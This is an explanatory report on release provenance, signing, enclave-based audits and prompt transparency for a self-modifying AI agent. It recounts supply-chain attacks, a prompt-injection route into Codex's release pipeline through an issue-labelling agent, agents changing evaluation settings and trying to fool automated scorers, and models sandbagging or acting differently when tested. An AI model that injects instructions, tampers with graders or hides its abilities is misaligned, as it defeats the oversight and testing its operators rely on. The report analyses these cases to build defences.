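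| Published model hosted by a provider | Within a stated tolerance | Test, threshold, error rates and date |
| Closed model hosted by a provider | Only named | Provider, exact name, dates of use and a stored profile of answers |

Version 42 runs on downloaded weights, so the company can list their digest, e85a…, in the manifest and claim to use an identical copy. If the company later switched to a closed model, it would have to replace that digest with the model's name and a date. It could add a digest supplied by the provider, as long as the record marks it as the provider's own statement.

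## The TanStack releases that were malicious and validly signed

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of free tools for building web applications. Every version had valid signed provenance that correctly named the project's repository and release workflow. The mail-order company would rely on the same kind of provenance to connect the code its reviewers approved with the package on its servers.

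TanStack distributes its packages through npm, the main JavaScript registry. Npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, accept uploads from anyone with an account, and the author may have built the package anywhere. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts these registries with Debian, which builds packages from source on its own machines. When a registry signs a package, the signature shows only that the file matches what somebody uploaded, so a thief who uploads with a stolen token gets the same signature as the real author. Provenance adds a link from the file to a repository and a build.

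### What one provenance statement contains

npm's provenance uses in-toto, an open format for statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is the name and digest of an artifact, and a predicate, which is the claim about it. The same format can hold a test result or a code review, since only the predicate changes. SLSA, the supply-chain specification, defines the predicate for build provenance.

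For the malicious TanStack packages, the main fields were as follows:

| Field | Content | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Name, version and digest of the package | Which file the statement is about |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance | How to interpret the rest |
| External parameters | Repository TanStack/router, workflow release.yml, branch main | Which instructions the build followed |
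| Resolved dependencies | The commit from which the workflow started | Which version of the source it used |
| Builder | A server hosted by GitHub | Who ran the build |
| Invocation | An identifier for one run of the workflow | Where to find that run's log and outcome |

All of this was accurate. The problem was in the fourth row, where npm's provenance lists the starting commit but not every outside package and cached file the build used.

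npm adds another attestation, signed with the registry's own key, to confirm that it published the version. PyPI has only a publish attestation, which records the authorised workflow that uploaded the file and does not describe the build. Many agents are Python programs, so their operators will often have less to check than TanStack's users did.

### Signing without a permanent key

A project that signs releases with a permanent private key has to guard it for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by giving each build a certificate that expires after about ten minutes.

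1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived credential that names the job's repository and workflow.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow.
4. The job signs the provenance statement and discards the private key.
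5. Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature and the time, so that a reader can later confirm that the certificate was valid at the moment of signing.

Trusted publishing uses the same identity for the upload. The package's owner tells the registry which workflow may publish, and the registry accepts that workflow's short-lived token in place of a stored password. npm made this generally available in July 2025 and generates provenance by default for packages published this way.

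The arrangement removes a password that somebody could steal from a laptop. But as Nesbitt points out, the workflow's identity is now the publishing credential, so whoever controls the workflow can publish. The workflow also uses that identity to obtain the signature, so an intruder inside the build can both publish and sign. The certificate's ten-minute lifetime does little to stop this, since the TanStack attackers needed only six minutes.

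### What the SLSA build levels require

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance:

| Build level | Requirement | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces provenance | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and authenticates the provenance | Impostor packages that claim to come from somebody else's repository |
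| 3 | The service also isolates each build from other builds and from its signing secrets | One job tampering with another, or forging its provenance |

Levels 2 and 3 differ mostly in whom the user has to trust. At level 3 the user trusts the platform, but at level 2 the user has to trust each developer, because anyone who can influence a project's pipeline can compromise the build.

Several reports described the malicious packages as having valid level 3 attestations. SLSA (2026) disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. The TanStack attack also planted false entries in a cache that another build used, read the platform's secrets, and influenced the environment of a later build, all of which level 3 forbids.

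### Six minutes on 11 May

A cache stores files from one job so that a later job doesn't have to download or build them again. TanStack's release workflow shared a cache with a less trusted job that ran code proposed by outsiders. The attacker used that cache to get code into the genuine release build, where it obtained the job's identity token and used it to publish the malicious releases.

According to traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own account, the attacker stole no npm tokens. The malicious versions appeared between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, with two for each affected package, according to GitLab's advisory. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes malware that stole credentials from developers and build systems and then spread. It eventually infected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company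 Mistral and the automation company UiPath. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* describes the attack as part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which the security company Socket had been following since 29 April.

The malicious code broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and both runs ended with the status "failure". The attacker's code had uploaded the packages directly, so they were published anyway. According to devtake, TanStack's developers considered the broken tests lucky.

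The maintainers also acknowledged that the project had no internal alert for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from an outsider about 20 minutes after it happened. npm's rules prevented them from removing the compromised versions immediately because other packages depended on those versions, and the files remained available for hours. Seven people had permission to publish, so an attacker could have published malicious releases with any one of their credentials, even without the workflow's weakness.

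### Did provenance fail?

trackr.live's *Mini Shai-Hulud and the Collapse of Software Provenance Trust* concludes that the industry's new publishing safeguards "did exactly nothing" once the attacker was inside the workflow. Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2* makes a narrower criticism. It notes that the attack did not break the build service, the identity tokens or Sigstore's certificate authority. What failed was the assumption that code running inside the job was the code its maintainers meant to run.

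The SLSA project largely agrees about the assumption but says provenance never guaranteed otherwise. Provenance records what a build platform observed, and someone still has to decide whether that is good enough. The project also argues that a level 3 platform would have blocked this attack, because the cached material could not have passed from one job to the other.

SLSA makes the stronger case about its own specification, but isolating builds from one another would not stop every malicious release. If the malicious code had arrived in an outside package that the release build was supposed to install, even perfect isolation would not have helped, because the build would have worked as designed and its provenance would again have been accurate. SLSA itself says that isolation doesn't guarantee well-intentioned source code. Projects on GitHub currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow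 that somebody else maintains, so their users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

"Exactly nothing" is too strong, because provenance can help investigators trace an attack. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came from the project's real workflow with valid attestations, while a later batch, uploaded with a leaked token, had none. Investigators could therefore separate the two routes. Provenance also makes it hard for an impostor to claim somebody else's repository as a package's source. It did not protect TanStack's users that evening, but it identified the workflow that investigators needed to examine.

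Checking the provenance more carefully would not have protected users, because all 84 versions would have passed a rule that accepted only the expected repository, workflow and builder. SLSA's newer Source Track, which records whether a commit received the required review, probably would not have caught the attack either, because the malicious material was in the cache and not in the commit.

The run's outcome was a better clue. The invocation field identifies the workflow run, and a checker that looked up the run would have found that it had failed, even though it published the package. SLSA notes that standard tools don't check this, and that an alert could have flagged such releases within minutes. The alert would not stop an attacker who kept the tests passing. If the build was reproducible, an independent rebuild like those Debian now requires would be harder to evade, because the rebuilder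 would not have used the poisoned cache.

An auditor of the mail-order company can treat the provenance of version 42 as evidence of which workflow built the package and from which commit, but not as evidence that reviewers approved everything in it. To support that second claim, the company has to control what else can enter the build.

### What changed afterwards

TanStack removed the type of workflow trigger that had let outsiders' code run with the project's privileges. It also pinned every outside component in its workflows to a commit digest, required login methods that resist phishing, and added automatic scans of its workflow files. It is reducing the number of people who can publish.

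In June 2026 GitHub, which owns npm, restricted cache writes by workflows that untrusted events trigger (Antipov, 2026, *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*). In September it gave projects finer control over permissions. The June restriction is probably more valuable, because it protects projects whose maintainers don't know about cache poisoning. GitHub has also outlined staged publishing, which would add a review period to a release. The TanStack attack published 14 malicious versions a minute, far too fast for anyone to stop by hand, so a delay would help even if the reviewers were not especially good.

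These measures did not end the problem. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a tool called OpenAPI React Query Codegen, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance.

In October, researchers disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing itself. npm had identified each trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, and a name can pass to somebody else. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages. npm now cancels a trust setting if nobody validates it within 48 hours, and it refuses to publish from workflows triggered by issue comments. A release record should identify the repository by its permanent ID as well as its name.

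### How Codex and Claude Code reach their users

Coding agents are software packages too, and companies distribute them in the same ways. OpenAI releases its coding agent, Codex, on npm by trusted publishing, and developers download it there millions of times a month. OpenAI also signs its macOS programs with a company certificate. Anthropic signs the macOS and Windows programs for Claude Code and publishes a list of digests with each release.

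Unlike provenance, a company certificate identifies only the signer, not the source or the build. It also lasts much longer than Sigstore's ten-minute certificates, so a single intrusion can cast doubt on many releases.

Malicious packages reached OpenAI twice in 2026. On 31 March, a North Korean group compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. *The Axios Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malicious code reached the system that signs OpenAI's macOS programs, including Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI found no compromise of user data but revoked and replaced the signing certificate as a precaution. Six weeks later, the TanStack malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the company re-signed all its applications, according to *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

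A release record that lists only "signed by OpenAI" would be of little use after such an incident. The record should also identify the certificate and the time of signing, so that an operator can tell which installed copies depend on a certificate the company has since revoked.

### An AI labeller beside the release pipeline

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Depi described a possible route into Codex's npm releases. When anyone opened a bug report in the public Codex repository, a workflow passed the text to a Codex agent whose only job was to sort reports by suggesting labels. A stranger could therefore put instructions for the agent in a report, a technique called prompt injection. The researchers traced a series of weaknesses leading from this labelling job towards the release job.

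Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, write that they could gain control over what OpenAI published, and stress that this was the real package and "not a test environment". Antipov is more cautious, reporting that the researchers ran commands and extracted credentials in their own test environment and did not produce a malicious release of Codex. OpenAI's public configuration gave the agent a stricter sandbox than the one they had escaped from. GitHub's June restriction on caches may also have blocked a later step, depending on the workflow's permissions. The finding is best read as a plausible attack route with only some steps proved.

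OpenAI corrected the configuration after receiving the report. The workflow now sends the text to a model with no tools for running commands. Depi initially received $1,000, and the final assessment is pending. There is no evidence that anyone infected the official package, and Codex users did not need to install a fix.

The repair is sensible because labelling a bug report requires only text. A stranger can still trick a model without tools into choosing a wrong label, but that does little harm.

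A self-modifying agent creates a similar problem even when no outsider is involved. When version 41 submits an edit, the company's pipeline runs the agent's new code to test it before any reviewer has approved it. If that test job shares a cache with the release job, unapproved code can influence the package that the company later signs. This might happen by accident, for example if a faulty tool writes to the wrong folder.

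The company should therefore treat the agent's proposed edits as GitHub now treats contributions from strangers. The test job should have no publishing identity and no write access to the release job's cache, and the release job should start from a clean machine and the approved commit. By its own account, SLSA cannot directly stop a producer who deliberately creates harmful code. An agent that writes its own releases is part of the producer, so neither provenance nor isolation can replace the review.

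### The agent-framework releases

Six days after Depi's disclosure, attackers used what appears to have been a simpler method against Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November they uploaded two malicious versions of its main Python package to PyPI. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, gives the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes the genuine version 1.26.0 |
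| 17 November, 20:35 | Malicious version 1.26.1 appears |
| 17 November, about 21:08 | Malicious version 1.26.2 appears |
| 17 November, about 21:30 | Neither version is available any longer |

Both versions stole passwords, tokens and other credentials, particularly those for Microsoft's cloud and for build systems. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company's scanner detected each version within three minutes.

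At its usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, the package would have had roughly 220 downloads in those 55 minutes. The number of victims is probably lower, since some downloads are automatic copies that never run. Read found that the attackers' collection point had captured at most 50 requests, any of which could contain working credentials for a company's cloud.

Taylor (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, confirmed that the malicious code was in the published packages, not the repository. Microsoft still took the repository offline, and on 25 November could not yet say when it would return. Taylor did not give a cause. Read thought that somebody might have built version 1.26.1 outside the normal release process and uploaded it directly, because the repository had no tag or release for that version. The version also differed from genuine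 releases, which consist of an installable package and a source archive and are published together with a core package of the same number. Version 1.26.1 had no source archive and still relied on core version 1.26.0.

Provenance can expose this sort of attack. If Microsoft's releases normally came with attestations from its workflow, a package uploaded directly with a stolen token would have lacked one, and users who required it would have rejected the package. Even without attestations, a rule that every version must match a tag in the repository would have stopped version 1.26.1, but the TanStack packages would have passed both checks.

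A manifest with exact versions and digests would have protected the mail-order company from both attacks, as long as nobody updated it while the malicious versions were available. Taylor warns that users may have received the malicious code if they installed the package without specifying an exact version or accepted an automatic update. An agent that maintains its own dependencies might well make such an update. The company could forbid the agent to adopt any package version less than, say, three days old, since defenders found and removed the malicious versions well within that time in both cases. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, which a person should approve.

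The attack also shows that a manifest has to list every file in the environment, not just the agent's own code. The installer had added a small start-up file to the Python environment, so the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the agent never used the package. A manifest of the agent's own code would not have changed. The second version used new file names, so a search for the first version's files would have missed it. A manifest of the whole environment would reveal either version, because any file that isn't on the list is suspect. Removing the package afterwards is not enough, and Taylor advises affected users to replace every credential the machine could reach and rebuild from a clean image.

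### One checker for many users

Signed provenance protects only those who check it, and AI agents rarely seem to. In an audit of 1,920 trials, coding assistants reportedly opened a provenance signal before installing a package in only 0.5% of cases (about ten), and never verified one. An instruction in the agent's prompt would be an unreliable fix, since the agent may ignore or edit it. The installation program should check provenance itself and stop the installation if the check fails.

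Thorough checking is a lot of work, however. Suppose version 42 depends on 300 packages, each with separate attestations for its build, code review and security scan. If 50 servers each check all 900 attestations, they perform 45,000 checks for one release. Each server also needs up-to-date rules about which builders and reviewers to accept.

A verification summary reduces this to one check per server. It is an attestation in which a trusted verifier states that it has examined an artifact's other attestations and reached a decision. SLSA defines a format for it. For the mail-order company, a summary might contain:

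| Field | Content for version 42 |
|---|---|
| Subject | b41c…, the digest of the manifest |
| Verifier | The company's security team |
| Time | When the team made the check |
| Policy | The digest of the rules it applied |
| Inputs | Digests of the attestations it examined |
| Result | Passed, with the SLSA levels reached |

The verifier checks the 900 attestations once and signs the summary. Each server then confirms the verifier's signature, the digest and the result, and installs the release. An auditor who doubts the decision can retrieve the listed attestations and reapply the same rules.

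The policy field matters as much as the result. A verifier that required only the expected repository and workflow would have passed the TanStack packages, and everyone who relied on its summary would have accepted them too. A stricter policy could also require a successful workflow run, a match from an independent rebuilder and a minimum age for every dependency. It is easier for one verifier to run these checks than for 50 servers or several thousand customers to do so.

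A summary can go out of date, just as an approval in a transparency log can. Servers should accept only recent summaries and request a new one before each installation. They also need a way to detect that the verifier has withdrawn a decision about software already running.

Because many machines depend on the verifier, attackers have a reason to steal its signing key. The company should keep the key and the policy on a system that neither the agent nor the build job can reach. If version 41 could edit the policy, it could approve version 42 without forging anything.

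## Attestable Audits and signatures from evaluators

Provenance can show where the version 42 package came from, but not whether the agent answers customers correctly. Suppose the release note also lists a 94% pass rate on the company's test orders. That score could come from a draft that the agent later edited, or from an easier set of orders than the company used for version 41. Someone could also have changed the number in the results file.

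*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common format for testing agents built with different software. A tester can check both the agent's answer and which tools it called, so an agent that reaches the right answer with a forbidden tool fails. But as of August 2026, ECP's reports are unsigned files that anyone who handles them can edit. Signatures are planned, along with digests of the test and the agent.

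Signing the reports won't be enough for a self-modifying agent. In ECP, a small adapter program on the agent's side of the connection supplies the list of tool calls. If the agent can edit that adapter, a signed report may contain a false list.

### What the tester has to sign

An evaluator signature is a tester's signature on results tied to the digest of the exact version tested. It needs at least six fields, shown here with invented values for version 42:

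| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | b41c…, the digest of the manifest | The score belongs to a draft |
| Test | 5e7a…, the digest of the orders and the grading code | Somebody used easier orders or a more lenient grader |
| Settings | Temperature, step limit, starting memory, attempts per order | Nobody can repeat the test or compare its score |
| Result | 470 of 500 orders correct | Somebody edits the score |
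| Date | Time from an independent timestamp service | Somebody backdates the test |
| Tester | Name and public key | Nobody is answerable for the result |

The version field has to identify the whole agent. Versions 41 and 42 use the same weights, e85a…, so a result tied only to the weights would match both versions.

The number of attempts can change a score enormously. Wattamwar and colleagues cite an agent that scored 97% when one success in three attempts was enough, and about 34% when all three had to succeed. An agent that succeeds on 70% of independent attempts would produce these figures, since

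1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97% and 0.7³ ≈ 34%

A signed result also doesn't show whether there were other, unpublished runs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research showing that one leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. The mail-order company could guard against this by recording the digests of the version and the test in a transparency log before each run. Readers of the log could then ask why an entry has no result.

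*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) suggests a similar precaution for public agencies that use AI to score grant proposals. The agency signs and logs its approved model and scoring rules in advance, so it can't later redefine which rules were approved.

An ordinary signature on these six fields takes almost no effort, but readers have to take the tester's word that the test took place as described. They can repeat the test themselves if the agent and the questions are available. Often they aren't available, because the developer wants to protect its weights and the tester wants to keep the questions out of future training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

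### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's operators. Intel and AMD make processors with this feature.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so a cloud company that copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

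The enclave can also prove to an outsider which software it loaded. This is called remote attestation, and it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a digest of the next layer before handing over control. This is a measured boot, and the combined digest is the measurement.
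3. The outsider sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with the nonce.
5. The outsider checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the expected value.

A common way to combine the digests in step 2 is

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is layer i, H computes a digest and mᵢ is the measurement so far. Each value depends on the one before, so a change to any layer alters the final measurement. The nonce prevents replay, as Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain. Without it, an operator could start the approved software once, save the signed measurement and present it again after switching to something else.

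The outsider also needs to know which measurement to expect. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compute it by rebuilding the published source. This isn't possible for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their source is secret, so users have to trust the chip maker for those.

A measurement identifies the software at start-up. If that software lets an administrator log in, the administrator can change the program after the chip has signed the measurement. Enclave software therefore has to disable remote logins and restrict what can leave the machine.

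### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other to test a model together. The audit has six steps:

1. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of keys. The chip signs the measurement of the image together with the new public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and confirm that the measurement matches the image they agreed on.
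3. The developer encrypts the weights with the enclave's public key, and the auditor does the same with the questions and grading code. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave computes digests of the model and the test, then runs them in a sandbox, so that neither can interfere with the software that measures and signs.
5. The test produces one overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the two digests.
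6. The enclave publishes the result and the signed statement in a transparency log, then shuts down.

Readers can see what score the model got on which test, but not the weights or the questions.

The published pseudocode for step 5 doesn't quite match this description, because the chip signs the digests of the model and the test but not the result, which the enclave publishes separately. If a developer copied the pseudocode, anyone could attach a different score to a valid signature. The pseudocode also omits protection against replay, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

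If the original model is too large for the enclave used in the audit, the developer can first quantize it in another enclave, which signs the digests of both versions. A reader can then follow the log from the original model to the quantized one and then to the test result.

In a third procedure, used after the audit, an enclave loads the model, stops if the model's digest doesn't match the audited one, and signs each answer together with the prompt and the audit result. A customer who receives a harmful answer can show the signed answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

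### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a GPU:

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
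|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. It costs about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a cost ratio of 21.7, but that matches the ordinary processor without an enclave.

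With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, so encryption and isolation were not the main expense. The price doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine, and the lack of a GPU accounts for most of the remaining expense.

The compressed model provably came from the original, but it answered 7.5 percentage points fewer questions correctly, so the link between them doesn't show that they perform equally well. Some of that gap may be chance, since a third run of the compressed model, on eight cores, scored 48.6%. The context size also differed. The rates of toxic replies, 2.4% and 2.6%, differ by one answer out of 500, which is far too little to conclude that compression is harmless. A release record should attribute the compressed model's score to that model only.

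Enclaves that include a GPU have since removed most of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of 1–3% in well-configured systems and 30–40% with standard settings. The GPU calculates as fast as it does outside an enclave, but encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command sent to it. In one experiment, generating a token required about 180 commands and took 2.41 times as long in the enclave. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

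Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low overhead figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that requests took about 21–30% longer on an older chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model of the size that Schnabl and colleagues used. Even the highest of these figures would be acceptable for an occasional audit.

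Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace trust in a chip with a mathematical proof that the computation was correct. Bicakci thinks they still require far too much computing power for large language models.

### Google's test of a proprietary model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the first test of this kind on a proprietary model, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running in an enclave with one NVIDIA GPU. AVERI, a non-profit auditor, supplied encrypted questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set on harmful content in the local context.

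Unlike the Cambridge prototype, this system had to handle secret code. Google wanted to hide parts of the program that runs Gemini, but hidden code could copy AVERI's questions and send them out. The proposed solution would let each side hide parts of its code. Software would check that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Google did not fully achieve this in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open functions was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system, because its build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

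These exceptions matter because an enclave normally guarantees that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, and here the cloud company also owned the model under test. The pilot shows that such an audit is practical, but AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. According to Trask and colleagues, the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not hardware speed.

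### When an ordinary signature is enough

The mail-order company probably doesn't need an enclave to test version 42. It owns the agent's code and has a copy of the weights, so it can give its test team both. An ordinary signature is enough if readers trust that team. Otherwise, an outside auditor can repeat the test.

An enclave is worth using when the tester can't have a copy of the model, or when the result has to convince people who trust neither the developer nor the tester. It also prevents mistakes such as attaching a result to the wrong version, because the software computes the digests during the test. But an enclave can't establish whether the test was suitable, so a named tester should sign its result as well.

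### Keeping the tester out of the agent's reach

A signature made on machines that the tested agent can alter gives little assurance, because the agent could change the grading before the evaluator signs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's machines. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents had earlier looked for ways to fool or tamper with an automated scorer.

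The company should run version 42 on one machine and keep the grading code, the expected answers, the settings and the signing key on another. The agent's machine should receive only the test orders and return only answers. The company should also record tool calls at the tools themselves, outside the agent's harness. These precautions would also stop the agent from certifying itself.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt the system if a model altered its harness, because the enclave's digest would stop matching. But a measurement taken at start-up stays the same when a program changes later, as their example of an administrator logging in shows. The enclave software would therefore have to measure the harness repeatedly or make it impossible to edit.

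### What can go wrong with a valid attestation

Like other hardware, enclaves have security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that use malicious interrupts, side-channel leaks or pairs of memory addresses made to refer to the same location. The attestation identifies the firmware version, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws. Somebody also has to recheck old results when researchers discover a new flaw.

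A connection to an enclave can be insecure even if the chip is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found a way to divert such connections, so that a user verifies a genuine enclave but then sends encrypted data to a compromised machine. The team tried seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Such an attack could expose an auditor's secret test. Attestable Audits uses a different connection method, so the attack may not apply to it directly.

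Every attestation also depends on the chip's maker. Anyone who obtained the maker's certification keys could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud service, so users had to trust one company.

Running the same audit on chips from several makers makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose there are three makers, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one's enclaves. The attacker can forge all three results with probability

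0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

but needs to break only one enclave to steal the weights or the questions, which has probability

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A poor test can also receive a valid signature. Bicakci makes this point about scoring rules for grants, where attestation would prove only that the agency applied flawed rules consistently. If none of the company's 500 test orders involves a database failure, version 42 could pass 94% of them and still tell customers that their orders don't exist whenever the database is down.

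Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and act more carefully than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on both problems. An enclave doesn't prevent either, and its unusual lack of outside connections might make a test easier to recognise. The company can reduce the risk by building its tests from real orders and comparing the results with the agent's behaviour in ordinary use.

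### When an old result expires

Changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model. Wattamwar and colleagues cite experiments in which performance depended mainly on how a system of agents divided roles, handed over tasks and managed shared information. The mobile-app test mentioned earlier suggests the same for a single agent, since one model's score depended heavily on its harness. The company should therefore not carry over version 41's score to version 42, even though the weights are identical.

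| Change | Effect on the old result |
|---|---|
| Any file in the manifest | The result applies only to the earlier version |
| The questions or grading code | The result is still true but not comparable with new scores |
| The agent's memory | The result applies only to the memory used in the test |
| A hosted model whose weights the company can't identify | The result expires on a date set in advance, or sooner if the model's answers change noticeably |
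| An error in the test or a flaw in the enclave | The tester reviews the result and, if necessary, withdraws it in the log |

The first row may seem too strict for a corrected spelling mistake. A tester could read the diff and sign a statement that the old result probably still applies, naming both versions. The record should mark this statement as an opinion, not a test result. This is reasonable if the correction is in a code comment, but risky if it is in a prompt.

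An agent that changes itself several times a day would need a new test after each change. The company could run a short test on every edit and the full test only on versions it intends to release. The full test has to come after the last edit, and the company should check that the digest in the signed result matches the digest of the release before installing the release.

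## Grok's altered prompt and Apple's log of running software

The mail-order company runs its last check just before it installs version 42, so it would miss a later edit to the prompt on the server. Something similar happened in May 2025 to Grok, a chatbot on the social network X. Apple has taken unusually extensive measures to prevent this in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that runs larger AI models for iPhones and Macs.

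### The change of 14 May 2025

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in the early hours of 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. Users noticed because the replies were off topic. Grok also told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claims as real, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

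xAI, the company behind Grok, explained the next evening that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Gizmodo quotes the time that xAI gave, "approximately 3:15 AM PST". California was on daylight time in May, so this could mean either 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. A release record should give times in UTC, because an hour's doubt makes it hard to match answers to the prompt that produced them.

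Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as admitting that the change had "circumvented" its review process for prompts. xAI did not say who made the edit or how. It reversed the change and promised checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, which suggests that at least one employee had been able to do so.

A perfect release record would not have helped unless someone compared it with the prompt in use. X users spotted the edit without a manifest only because it was so clumsy. An edit that affected one answer in a thousand could have lasted much longer.

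### What became of the promises

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, make its code review stricter and monitor Grok around the clock, as Gonzales reports. IT-Online quotes its assurance that the public could comment on "every prompt change". Outsiders can check only the first promise.

xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote in a post he later deleted that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

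xAI did publish the prompts, but the copies were incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line does not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand. Willison's suggestion, that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, would have removed the most likely cause of the gap.

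In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still described the releases as regular, but they may have stopped soon afterwards. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, indicated in late May 2026 that the last change was about six months old. One tracking site is weak evidence, but Willison (2026) also wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing its chat systems' prompts.

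Grok's later problems mostly had other causes. Around the turn of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. According to Masnick and Bode (2026), Grok would do this for anyone who asked, with no secret edit involved. In November 2026, a flaw in Grok Build, the company's coding agent, exposed sensitive data from thousands of users, according to Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*. The company, which its *Terms of Service* (2026) now call SpaceXSI, was among the victims. Comparing the live system with an approved version would probably have caught neither problem, because the approved version seems to have been at fault.

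### What a prompt on GitHub can prove

A published prompt lets outsiders read an agent's instructions and see how they change, and the commit identifier fixes the exact text in the repository. But the server may be using a different text, as the missing line of July 2025 showed. A regulator who receives a copy of the prompt from the developer also can't tell from it whether the server is using that text.

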